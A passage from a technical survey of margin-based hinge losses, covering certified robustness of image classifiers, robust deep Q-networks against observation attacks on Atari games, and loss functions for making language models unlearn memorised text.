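On a larger network for SVHN, the results were more modest. The median certified radius was above 0.029, and clean accuracy fell from 98.31 per cent with weight decay to 96.38 per cent. Under a Carlini-Wagner attack of size 0.5, accuracy was 55.11 per cent instead of 20.98. A version with c = 0.1 and some changes to the architecture raised the median radius above 0.08, but accuracy dropped to 86 per cent. If c is extremely large, the best solution is a network that gives every image the same logits. That network has L = 0, so no attack can change its answer, but it also can't distinguish between images.

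### Losses for 1-Lipschitz networks

Most later work builds the bound into the network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, the whole network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and κ = √2 · ε stays fixed throughout training. An orthogonal weight matrix has this property because it rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Brau and colleagues describe three ways to obtain such layers, which are to add a penalty that makes the weights approximately orthogonal, to use a formula that turns unrestricted parameters into an orthogonal matrix, or to have the optimiser take steps that keep the matrix orthogonal.

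Such a network can still have tiny margins, which make its certified radii valid but too small to be useful. The hinge max(0, √2 · ε − m) addresses this directly, since it reaches zero exactly when the certified radius reaches ε. Brau and colleagues derive it from the definition of certified accuracy. They also describe a smooth version that subtracts an offset from the correct logit, divides all logits by a temperature t, and multiplies the resulting cross-entropy by t. This is the log-sum-exp form of the multi-class hinge, where the offset is κ and t is T.

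One early experiment favours the hard form. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) reports that a multi-class hinge worked better on MNIST than Lipschitz-margin training. The networks had an L∞ Lipschitz constant of 1,000, and the margin threshold was 100 or 300. Since the L∞ certificate divides the margin by 2L, meeting these thresholds guarantees radii of 0.05 and 0.15. The threshold of 300 corresponds to a moderate distance here because the Lipschitz constant is so large, though it would seem far too high in an ordinary network.

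Another option is the hinge Kantorovich-Rubinstein loss, which combines a hinge with a term that widens the average gap between the scores of two classes. That term needs no floor, because a 1-Lipschitz network cannot widen the gap indefinitely on a fixed set of images. According to Béthune and colleagues, setting the hinge's weight α to 0 favours robustness over accuracy, because training then only widens the average gap, while increasing α makes the loss behave more like a plain hinge. *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks* (2025) uses this loss to train networks for conformal prediction, in which a classifier returns a set of plausible classes instead of one.

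*Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies the hinge to the sensitivity itself, penalising a network when its local Lipschitz constant exceeds a target. A high target leaves the hinge inactive, while a low one can allow a larger radius but restricts the network more. The chosen target, 0.032, was the smallest that still behaved differently from a target of zero and had little effect on accuracy.

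### MACER and noise-smoothed classifiers

Randomised smoothing gives a certificate without a Lipschitz bound on the original network. It adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of the image, classifies each copy, and returns the most common answer. If the winning class gets a share p_A of the votes and the runner-up p_B, the certified L2 radius is

(σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

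where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a normal distribution. With σ = 0.25 and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the radius is 0.32. The formula is again a margin between the top two classes, with Φ⁻¹ of the vote shares in place of logits.

Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *MACER*, trained networks to enlarge this radius directly. Their loss is cross-entropy plus

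λ · (σ/2) · max(0, γ − (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))),

with the second term only for images that the smoothed classifier gets right. Counting votes gives no usable gradient, so during training they replaced the vote shares with average softmax probabilities over 16 noisy copies.

Here, the flat part of the hinge also helps keep training stable. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is about 5.7 at a probability of 0.9 and about 2,500 at 0.9999, so maximising the radius without a limit would produce exploding gradients on the easiest images. The hinge gives those images zero gradient. Zhai and colleagues chose it for this stability and because it can serve as an upper bound on the robustness error. They cite Carlini and Wagner only for the attack.

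They set γ to 8, which corresponds to a radius of 1 when σ = 0.25. A small γ reduced certified accuracy at large radii because training stopped enlarging radii past the threshold. Raising γ or λ increased robustness but lowered clean accuracy, and λ had the stronger effect. The table compares the certified accuracy of their networks on CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.25 with that of networks trained on noisy images with cross-entropy alone and networks that also used adversarial training.

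| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 0.75 | Average radius | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 75% | 60% | 43% | 26% | 0.416 | 1.3 |
| Noise and adversarial training | 74% | 67% | 57% | 47% | 0.538 | 82.9 |
| MACER | 81% | 71% | 59% | 43% | 0.556 | 61.6 |

MACER did better than adversarial training up to a radius of 0.5 and worse at 0.75. Its average radius was only 3 per cent larger, so its main advantages are higher clean accuracy and shorter training. On ImageNet, MACER took 118 hours to train and adversarial training took 193. Training with noise alone took far less time than either.

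### Certified accuracy in 2026

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) has the strongest recent results for 1-Lipschitz networks. Hu and colleagues trained networks with up to two billion parameters by using an optimiser that keeps the weight matrices orthogonal and replacing convolutions with shifts of the image features. They used the adaptive-threshold loss from *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*. The table shows certified accuracy at three L2 radii. AOL is an older method, and BRONet is the network of Lai and colleagues.

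| Data | Network | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, synthetic images added | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |

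AOL has the lowest clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, but its certified accuracy at 108/255 is the highest among the networks trained without synthetic images. A ranking at one radius can therefore depend as much on a choice about which distances matter as on the quality of a method.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate networks with the same architecture for test radii of 36/255 and 1, each with a maximum training radius 1.5 times the test radius. For a 1-Lipschitz network, these training radii correspond to thresholds of about 0.30 and 2.1. The first network reached 57.0 per cent clean and 41.2 per cent certified accuracy. The second reached 41.0 and 22.4 per cent, so the sevenfold increase in radius lowered clean accuracy by 16 points.

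Randomised smoothing does considerably better at the larger radius. In 2020, a MACER network with σ = 0.5 already had a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 64 per cent at radius 0 and 43 per cent at radius 1. However, smoothing's certificates hold only with high probability and each takes many passes through the network, whereas a 1-Lipschitz network's certificate holds with certainty and takes one pass.

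These figures can't be compared with robust accuracy at an L∞ size of 8/255. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.74, about twelve times the radius of 36/255. The certificates cover every change within the certified radius, but those changes are much smaller than the ones the usual attacks make.

So far, the approach works mainly for image classifiers that don't use attention, the core operation in language models. Standard attention multiplies functions of the input by one another, so its sensitivity has no upper limit and the certificate does not apply. Replacements with a finite Lipschitz constant exist, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

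## Keeping a reinforcement-learning agent's action stable

A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes an observation, such as a video game frame, and estimates for each available action how much reward the agent will collect from then on, with later rewards counting for less. These estimates are called Q-values, and the agent normally takes the action with the highest one.

An attacker can make a reinforcement-learning agent act badly by slightly changing what it observes, without changing the game itself. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) changed each pixel of Atari game frames by at most 1/255, one step on an 8-bit grey scale. An ordinary DQN that had won every game of Pong by 21 points then lost every game by 21.

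### The agent's own choice as the label

Their defence, SA-DQN (state-adversarial DQN), adds this term to the usual training loss:

sum over states s of max( max over ŝ near s and a ≠ a* of [Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*)], −c ).

Here a* is the action with the highest Q-value on the true observation s, and ŝ is any observation the attacker could put in its place. The constant c is small and positive. Apart from the search over ŝ, this is the Carlini-Wagner expression:

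| Carlini-Wagner attack | SA-DQN |
|---|---|
| Logit Z_i on the altered image | Q-value Q(ŝ, a) on the altered observation |
| Target class t | Action a* |
| Highest logit among the other classes | Highest Q-value among the other actions |
| Floor at −κ | Floor at −c |
| Minimise over the image | Maximise over ŝ, then minimise over the weights |

Zhang and colleagues call the term "hinge-like" and do not cite Carlini and Wagner. They treat a* as the correct label in a classification problem, and note that cross-entropy could do the same job. (Their paper uses κ for the coefficient of the term, which is λ here.)

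Unlike a classifier's labels, a* comes from the network being trained, so the term stabilises whichever action currently ranks first, even a poor one. This is a good reason to let the agent learn the game before adding the term. Zhang and colleagues trained for 6 million frames, leaving the term out for the first 1.5 million and then gradually increasing the size of the allowed change.

### From a stable action to a bound on lost reward

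The argument for the term rests on a theorem that bounds how much reward an attacker can take away. In any state, the lost reward is at most a constant α times the largest total variation distance between the agent's action probabilities with and without the attack. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. A greedy agent puts all its probability on one action, so the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes. The only way to reduce the bound is therefore to keep the top action the same.

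The constant is α = 2(1 + γ/(1 − γ)²) · R, where R is the largest reward in a single step and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much less later rewards count. The Atari agents had γ = 0.99 and rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so α is 19,802. But with these settings an agent's total discounted reward lies between −100 and 100, so no attack can reduce it by more than 200. If the attacker can change the action in even one state, the bound is too large to be useful.

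Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found a small error in the constant, which should be 2R/(1 − γ)², or 20,000 here. They also replaced the largest distance with the average over the states that the agent visits when nobody attacks it. This version is more useful because it stays informative as long as the attacker can change the action in no more than 1 per cent of those states. At 0.1 per cent, the agent loses at most 20. The average also better fits the training term, which adds up violations over a batch of states.

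### Searching for the worst observation, or bounding it

The inner maximum runs over every allowed change to the frame, which is far too many to try. Zhang and colleagues used two substitutes.

One way to search for the worst observation is projected gradient descent (PGD), as in adversarial training. Here, PGD looks for an observation ŝ that raises Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*), where a is the strongest competing action. It may miss the worst observation, so the training loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss.

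The second, convex relaxation, computes an upper limit on that difference that holds for all allowed observations at once. Its simplest form, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit for every number through the network. If two inputs both lie between 0.4 and 0.6, subtracting one from the other gives a result between −0.2 and 0.2. The limits are valid but often too wide. Suppose two units both compute this same subtraction and the next layer subtracts one unit's output from the other's. The result is always 0, but the computed limits are −0.4 and 0.4. Zhang and colleagues found plain intervals too inaccurate for stable training, so they used a tighter but slower method.

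If the upper limit is below zero for every competing action, it also certifies that no allowed change can alter the agent's choice in that state. Training took about 15 hours for an ordinary DQN, 40 with PGD and 50 with the relaxation.

### Results on four Atari games

The table gives the average score without an attack and then under a 10-step PGD attack of size 1/255. "Adversarial training" means an attacker altered half of the frames during training. The last column gives the share of actions the relaxation certified. The RoadRunner scores for the ordinary DQN come from a later test by Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*.

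| Game | Ordinary DQN | Adversarial training | SA-DQN, PGD | SA-DQN, relaxation | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 / −21.0 | 10.1 / −21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 21.0 / 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 34.0 / 0.0 | 25.4 / 0.0 | 33.9 / 23.7 | 30.0 / 30.0 | 100% |
| BankHeist | 1,308 / 56 | 1,126 / 9 | 1,245 / 1,006 | 1,235 / 1,232 | 98.4% |
| RoadRunner | 43,390 / 0 | 22,944 / 14 | 34,032 / 20,402 | 44,638 / 44,732 | 47.5% |

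The relaxation gave clearly better protection than PGD in every game except Pong, where agents trained with either method kept the full score. Its main drawback was a loss of four points on Freeway. The test attack raised cross-entropy, whereas training had used the margin, so the agents had not simply learned to resist the loss used in the test. Running the attack for 50 steps did no further damage to the agents trained with the relaxation.

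In Pong, the certificates cover every frame of the tested games, so no attack of this size could have changed those scores. In RoadRunner, they cover less than half of the actions, so a stronger attack might have lowered the high score. PGD is designed only to change the agent's action, and the new action may be just as good. Oikarinen and colleagues saw some scores rise under attack.

### What a constant threshold does to Q-values

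Q-values predict reward, so they can't be rescaled freely as a classifier's logits can. Training two Q-values to differ by a threshold therefore means training the agent to predict that one action is better than another by at least that amount, which may be false. Oikarinen and colleagues raise this objection to SA-DQN, which they report uses a threshold of c = 1.

Suppose two actions have true values of 10.0 and 9.9, and the network estimates both perfectly. Even without an attack, the SA-DQN term is max(9.9 − 10.0, −1) = −0.1. Because this is above the floor of −1, the gradient pushes the first estimate up and the second down at full strength. Reaching the floor would take estimates such as 10.45 and 9.45, both wrong by 0.45. The term pushes for this separation even though choosing the worse action would lose only 0.1 in value.

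The ordinary DQN loss pulls the estimates back, but small errors can build up. It trains each Q-value towards the immediate reward plus γ times the highest Q-value in the next state, so an overestimate in one state spreads to the states before it. By a rough calculation with λ = 0.01, one of the three values Zhang and colleagues tried, the term raises the highest Q-value in a state by only about 0.01 if every state has its own adjustable Q-values. But if every state is short of the threshold and γ = 0.99, these shifts add up to 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1.

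Oikarinen and colleagues compared predicted with actual discounted rewards over an episode of Freeway, and SA-DQN's predictions were consistently too high.

### A threshold of half the gap

Their own method, RADIAL-RL, sets a separate threshold for each pair of actions. For the action a that the agent took, let D(y) = max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, y)) be its lead over another action y on the true observation. The DQN version adds

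sum over y of D(y) · max(0, upper(y) − lower(a) + 0.5 · D(y)).

Here interval bound propagation computes upper(y) and lower(a), which are limits on the two Q-values under any allowed change. Training treats D(y) as a constant, so the network cannot reduce the loss by shrinking D(y).

For the actions worth 10.0 and 9.9, the threshold is 0.05. Without an attack, the limits equal the Q-values, and 9.9 − 10.0 + 0.05 is negative, so the term is zero. If an attacker can move each Q-value by 0.04, the overlap is 9.94 − 9.96 + 0.05 = 0.03, and multiplying by the lead of 0.1 gives a loss of 0.003.

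In effect, the term penalizes the network when an attack uses up more than half of the lead. The network can avoid the penalty by making its Q-values less sensitive to the observation, without changing the values themselves. With c = 1 that is impossible here, because a lead of 0.1 is too small even without an attack. The factor D(y) in front also gives more weight to worse mistakes. If the actions were worth 10.0 and 8.0, both the threshold and the weight would be 20 times as large.

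Like the Weston-Watkins loss, the formula sums over all competing actions. Oikarinen and colleagues derived it from bounds on the network's outputs, as a penalty on overlapping ranges, not from the Carlini-Wagner attack.

They compared the two methods on agents trained to resist changes of 1/255. The last column shows their "greedy worst-case reward" for changes of that size, which is the reward the agent earns if, at every step, it takes the action with the lowest Q-value among those the bounds cannot rule out.

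| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Greedy worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | −19.75 | 21.0 |
| Pong | RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| Freeway | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 27.65 | 30.0 |
| Freeway | RADIAL-DQN | 33.2 | 33.35 | 29.1 | 33.25 |
| BankHeist | SA-DQN | 1,237.6 | 1,237.0 | 1,130.0 | 1,196.5 |
| BankHeist | RADIAL-DQN | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,182.5 | 1,344.5 |
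| RoadRunner | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 3,350 | 0 |
| RoadRunner | RADIAL-DQN | 44,495 | 44,445 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

The most striking result is SA-DQN's zero on RoadRunner, where it scored 44,300 under PGD. The zero means that nothing guarantees the 44,300. It does not prove that a better attack would reduce the score to zero, since loose bounds can admit actions that no attack could trigger.

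RADIAL-DQN also had more training, since it started from a fully trained ordinary agent and added 4.5 million frames. In *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) later gave both methods the same starting agent and the same 4.5 million frames. On BankHeist, RADIAL-DQN still scored higher, with 1,341.8 both without an attack and under PGD, while the other method scored 1,236.0 and 1,232.2. Extra training therefore does not explain the gap on BankHeist, though the methods also differ in their bounds, their weights and the number of competing actions they penalise.

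### How sensitive the factor is

Oikarinen and colleagues chose the factor 0.5 for simplicity and did not tune it, but they later tried other values on two games. A factor of 0, which requires only that the two ranges not overlap, did not give the robustness they wanted. The table shows the scores for the other values.

| Game | Factor | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
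| BankHeist | 0.25 | 1,347.5 | 1,214.5 | 1,257 | 1,113.5 |
| BankHeist | 0.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,349.5 | 1,348 | 1,182.5 |
| BankHeist | 0.75 | 896 | 896 | 896 | 896 |
| RoadRunner | 0.25 | 20,385 | 15,135 | 10,795 | 11,220 |
| RoadRunner | 0.5 | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |
| RoadRunner | 0.75 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 | 4,870 |

At 0.75, the requirement is that an attack reduce the lead by no more than a quarter. The scores are low and identical at every attack size, which suggests that these agents hardly respond to what they observe. Oikarinen and colleagues think the requirement was too strict and training collapsed to a simple policy.

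The result for 0.25 on RoadRunner is harder to explain. A weaker requirement should not halve the score when there is no attack, so some of the drop may be chance variation between training runs. Even so, a relative threshold has the advantage of adapting to the size of each gap, but its factor clearly needs tuning too.

### Robust Q-values without a margin term

Zhang and colleagues had also shown that, under attack, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Their example has three states, and the attacker can make any state look like any other. The policy that is best without an attack is worth 100, but it is worth 0 under attack. Acting at random is worth 50 from every state, attacked or not. Always taking the first action is worth 0 from one state and 100 from the other two. Training for robustness may therefore mean giving up some reward.

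Li and colleagues avoid this conflict by assuming that an allowed change never turns one state into another with a different best action. Under this assumption, the best ordinary policy is also the best policy under attack. Strictly, the assumption requires states with different best actions to be further apart than the attacker can reach. This is plausible for Atari frames at 1/255, because a moving object usually changes some pixels by much more than one grey level, but less so for a robot whose joint angles vary continuously.

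Their method, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), has no margin term and no threshold. It changes the ordinary DQN loss to

max over ŝ near s of | r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(ŝ, a) |,

where r is the reward and s′ the next state. The network has to predict the right value for the action taken from every nearby observation, not just the true one.

If every Q-value is within δ of its true value on all nearby observations, an attacker can only make the agent switch between actions whose true values differ by at most 2δ. With actions worth 10.0 and 9.9, errors below 0.05 keep the choice fixed. Larger errors may let the attacker change it, but the agent then loses only 0.1 in value, so near-ties need no special treatment.

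A small average error doesn't give this protection, because the Q-values may have narrow spikes close to almost every state. On RoadRunner, an agent trained on the average error scored 43,795 without an attack and 0 under PGD, while CAR-DQN scored 49,500 and 48,230. CAR-DQN also gives more weight to the examples with the largest errors in each batch. With equal weights it still scored 40,890 and 36,760, so most of the robustness came from the search over nearby observations.

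When both methods used PGD for this search, CAR-DQN did much better than SA-DQN. On RoadRunner, CAR-DQN scored 49,700 without an attack and 43,286 with one, while SA-DQN scored 33,380 and 20,482. When CAR-DQN and RADIAL-DQN both used interval bounds, CAR-DQN scored only slightly higher on BankHeist under attack, with 1,347.6 compared to 1,341.8. Training took 14 hours for CAR-DQN, 12 for RADIAL-DQN and 27 for SA-DQN.

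Li and colleagues argue that agents trained with the earlier regularisers learn worse actions because the regularisers' objectives differ from the ordinary loss. This explanation fits SA-DQN better than RADIAL-DQN, which scored slightly higher than the ordinary DQN on BankHeist even without an attack (1,341.8 against 1,317.2).

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a longer version, builds the assumption into the problem definition and argues that it excludes very few states in complex tasks. It also extends the method to PPO, an algorithm that trains action probabilities directly, and tests it on simulated robots. The theory assumes a finite set of actions, but these robots choose from a continuous range.

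### Adjusting the weight during training

SA-DQN and RADIAL-RL both need a coefficient that balances reward against robustness, and researchers usually find it by trying several values. Andam and colleagues let training adjust it instead. They set a limit on how much reward an attack may cost, as a fraction of the agent's current reward, and estimate an upper bound on the actual cost. After each round of training, the coefficient changes to

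max(0, λ + step size × (estimated cost − limit)).

The coefficient λ therefore rises while the agent is too fragile and falls once it is robust enough. Setting the step size to zero keeps λ fixed.

The experiments, from September 2026, all use PPO to train simulated robots on continuous control. There are three walking or hopping robots, and the penalty is a divergence between action distributions rather than a margin hinge. The table compares a fixed and an adjusted weight for this penalty, which Zhang and colleagues designed for PPO. "Attacked" is the lowest average score against three families of attack, with a total of 2,328 trained attackers for each method and robot.

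| Robot | Fixed, no attack | Fixed, attacked | Adjusted, no attack | Adjusted, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 4,903 | 3,796 | 4,983 | 4,802 |
| Hopper | 3,555 | 1,129 | 2,276 | 1,074 |
| Walker2d | 6,129 | 401 | 5,763 | 3,866 |

The adjusted weight helped greatly on Walker2d and moderately on HalfCheetah. On Hopper it reduced the ordinary score by a third and did not improve robustness.

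It also replaces one setting with another, since someone still has to choose the limit. Of the limits tried, 50 per cent worked best on HalfCheetah, 20 per cent on Hopper and 10 per cent on Walker2d, and the table uses the best one for each robot. On Walker2d, raising the limit from 10 to 50 per cent reduced the score under one family of attacks from 4,858 to 1,679. A limit on lost reward is at least easier to interpret than a coefficient. For a Q-network, the limit could instead apply to the share of states in which an attack changes the action, but these experiments do not test that.

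## Making a language model stop preferring a token

SA-DQN and RADIAL-RL keep an agent's preferred action ranked first, whereas unlearning uses the same kind of comparison to stop a token from ranking first. If a language model has memorised a page of a novel, the next token of the original has the highest logit at almost every position on that page, so the model can reproduce the page from its opening words.

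The surest way to make a model forget a text is to retrain it without that text, but this takes too much compute to repeat for every deletion request. Unlearning methods instead adjust the trained model to make the texts to be forgotten (the forget set) less likely. They usually also train on a retain set to protect the model's other abilities. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes methods that aim to remove knowledge from methods that only suppress it in the output. It also discusses recent findings that many methods meant to remove knowledge may in practice only suppress it.

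### Gradient ascent and its missing floor

The simplest method is gradient ascent. Ordinary training lowers the cross-entropy −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the next token in the text. Gradient ascent instead lowers ln p for every token in the forget set. Unlike cross-entropy, which cannot fall below zero, ln p goes to minus infinity as p approaches zero.

Gradient ascent on the cross-entropy loss reverses the signs of the gradient, so the entry for the unwanted token is 1 − p, where p is that token's probability. For the logits (2.0, 1.5, −1.0) with the first token unwanted, the reversed gradient is (0.40, −0.37, −0.03). If training lowers the first logit to −5, the token's probability falls to about 0.001, but the gradient grows to (1.00, −0.92, −0.08). Gradient ascent therefore pushes hardest on tokens to which the model already gives very low probability, and every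 step also changes weights that the model uses for other text.

A common remedy, gradient difference, adds the ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set to the loss. This counteracts the damage, but the forgetting term is still unbounded below.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) introduced a different loss, NPO. It comes from preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. NPO treats the forgotten text as a rejected response and leaves out the preferred one:

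−(2/β) · ln σ(−β · r).

Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the text's current probability to its probability before unlearning, σ is the logistic function, and β is a positive constant. *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) points out that this loss has a lower bound for any finite β.

The loss has the same gradient as gradient ascent, multiplied by 2σ(βr). This factor starts at 1 and shrinks as the text becomes less likely, though it can shrink slowly. With β = 0.1, it is still 0.40 when the text has become a million times less likely. A later variant, SimNPO, adjusts for the length of the text and does not need the original model. Neither loss specifies which token should replace the forgotten one.

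### The Inverted Hinge Loss

Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, proposed a loss that does choose a replacement:

1 + p − q,

where p is the probability of the forgotten token and q that of its runner-up. They call it the Inverted Hinge Loss and say that Cortes and Vapnik's hinge loss from 1995, used in support vector machines, inspired it. They cite Carlini's work on memorised training data, but not the Carlini-Wagner attack.

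The formula is the hinge loss for making a model stop preferring a token, with probabilities instead of logits and a threshold of 1. It doesn't take a maximum with zero, and adding one would change nothing, because p − q, the token's probability minus the runner-up's, cannot fall below −1. The loss therefore cannot fall below zero, and it approaches zero only as the runner-up's probability approaches 1. It is bounded, but it has no flat region to mark when a token has been forgotten well enough.

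The gradient with respect to the logits is

- p(1 − p + q) for the forgotten token,
- −q(1 − q + p) for the runner-up,
- p_v(q − p) for any other token v.

The paper's main text has an extra −1 in the third formula, but the derivation in its appendix is correct. In the three-token example, the gradient is about (0.46, −0.45, −0.01). The table shows how strongly three losses push down the forgotten token when it and the runner-up have all the probability between them.

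| Probability of the forgotten token | Gradient ascent | Inverted Hinge Loss | Logit hinge, κ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0 |

The last row shows why the Inverted Hinge Loss is more stable than gradient ascent. The first row shows that training with this loss also starts slowly when the token is firmly memorised, the same weakness that Carlini and Wagner found in probability margins in 2016.

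Without a flat region, the loss also keeps changing the probabilities of other tokens. If the forgotten token has a probability of 0.01 and the runner-up 0.5, the gradient is only 0.015 on the forgotten token's logit but −0.255 on the runner-up's. Training then mainly makes the model more confident in the runner-up. With a threshold of 0.2, the loss max(0, 0.2 + p − q) would already be zero.

Some newer unlearning losses do have a flat region. *BLADE* (2026) uses max(0, τ · H_max − H), where H is the entropy of the next-token probabilities, which measures how evenly they are spread, and H_max is its highest possible value. With τ = 0.5 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gradient at a position becomes zero once the entropy reaches that of a uniform choice among 179 tokens. Unlike a margin loss, which makes the model prefer another token, this loss makes it uncertain. *Learning What to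 Forget* (2026) keeps the gradient-ascent objective but makes it level off, so it is bounded below.

### Results on GPT-Neo and TOFU

Cha and colleagues tested their loss on GPT-Neo, a family of small open language models. They ran the experiment on each of five forget sets, which had 32 memorised passages of 200 tokens each. After each pass through the data, they measured how much of the passages the model could still reproduce and how many of their tokens it predicted correctly. They counted unlearning as successful when both figures fell below those for text the model had never seen.

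The table shows perplexity on the Pile, the text used to train these models. Perplexity is the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token, so a value of 18 is equivalent to choosing among 18 equally likely tokens. The hinge runs use the same retain term as gradient difference.

| Training | 125 million parameters | 1.3 billion | 2.7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 17.8 | 11.5 | 10.4 |
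| Gradient ascent | 577.8 | 15.8 | 17.9 |
| Gradient difference | 54.2 | 10.8 | 17.9 |
| Inverted Hinge Loss | 18.1 | 11.0 | 10.7 |
| Gradient difference, adapters | 129.4 | 31.8 | 61.1 |
| Inverted Hinge Loss, adapters | 32.9 | 14.9 | 22.2 |
| Inverted Hinge Loss, adapters with special start | 24.0 | 14.7 | 16.0 |

When training changed all the weights, the hinge left the smallest model almost undamaged, while gradient ascent made it useless. Gradient difference is the fair comparison because it has the same retain term. Compared with gradient difference, the hinge clearly helped two of the models and made no real difference to the 1.3-billion-parameter model. The hinge was slow on the smallest model, needing 17.2 passes through the data compared with 4.6.

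The lower rows are for low-rank adapters, which are small trainable matrices added to a model whose own weights stay fixed. They held between 0.7 and 1.6 per cent of the parameters. The hinge still did much better than gradient difference, but it no longer left the models nearly intact. The 1.3-billion model still predicted 44.6 per cent of the forgotten tokens after the maximum of 20 passes, so its perplexity of 14.9 partly reflects incomplete forgetting.

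Cha and colleagues attribute the slow progress to the adapters' random starting values. Their full method, LoKU, starts the adapters from the parts of the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. On the smallest model, this reduced the number of passes from 11.4 to 6.0.

Incomplete forgetting also matters on TOFU, a benchmark of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. A model learns all the answers and then has to forget some of the authors. The table gives results for Microsoft's Phi-1.5, which has 1.3 billion parameters, after five training passes to forget 10 per cent of the authors. Utility combines several measures of how well the model answers other questions.

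| Model | Probability of the forgotten answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Trained without the forget set | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| Gradient difference | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| NPO | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Inverted Hinge Loss | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| LoKU | 0.19 | 0.51 |

Training with the hinge alone preserved the model's utility but had not yet made it forget much. LoKU made the model forget roughly as much as gradient difference did and kept nearly all its utility, which is much better evidence for the loss than the hinge-only result.

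In some runs on a larger model, forgetting reached its best point and then got worse as training continued. Cha and colleagues found this point by comparing the model with one trained without the forget set, but no such model is available in real use. They leave the choice of when to stop to future work.

### Margin Self-Correction

Di Gennaro, Shevchenko and Yang (2026), in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction*, built a stopping rule into the loss. Their method, MASC, compares the logit of the forgotten token, Z_y, with its k strongest alternatives:

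m = β · Z_y − ln( sum over the k alternatives v of exp(β · Z_v) ).

This is the log-sum-exp form of the margin, and a larger β brings the comparison closer to the runner-up alone. (This β is unrelated to the one in NPO.)

For β = 1, the logistic function turns m into the probability that the forgotten token would have if the model could output only that token or one of the k alternatives. This probability is at most ρ exactly when m is at most ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)). This threshold is −2.20 for ρ = 0.1, 0 for ρ = 0.5 and 0.85 for ρ = 0.7.

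In the three-token example with k = 2, the margin is 2.0 − ln(e^1.5 + e^(−1.0)) = 0.42. With ρ = 0.1, the forgotten token's logit has to fall by 2.62 if the other logits stay the same. With ρ = 0.7, the condition already holds, even though the token is still the model's first choice.

The forget loss at each position is

max(0, m − ln(ρ/(1 − ρ)) + η) / η.

The small positive buffer η makes training continue slightly past the threshold. While the loss is positive, its gradient is β/η on the forgotten token's logit. The alternatives' logits share a gradient of the same total size and opposite sign, and the most likely alternatives get the largest shares. The loss is a true hinge, so the gradient is exactly zero once the forgotten token is far enough below the threshold.

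Di Gennaro and colleagues introduce the hinge as a substitute for counting the positions that break the condition. They apply it to logits because a penalty on probabilities would have weak gradients. They do not cite the Carlini-Wagner attack.

The full objective adds λ times the forget loss to a retain term. That term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the original and the updated model's next-token probabilities on the retain set. Training updates only low-rank adapters:

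```
repeat:
    take a batch from the forget set and a batch from the retain set
    at each forgotten position, find the k strongest alternatives
        and compute the hinge on m
    update the adapters to lower
        retain divergence + lambda * average hinge
    from time to time:
        draw 8 to 16 other sequences from the forget set
        measure the share of positions with m above the threshold
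        stop if the average share is at most alpha
```

The check needs no separate test questions or saved checkpoints. Across five random seeds, training on TOFU stopped after 80 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 6.5. The same check would not work for SimNPO or gradient difference, because neither reduced the measured share much.

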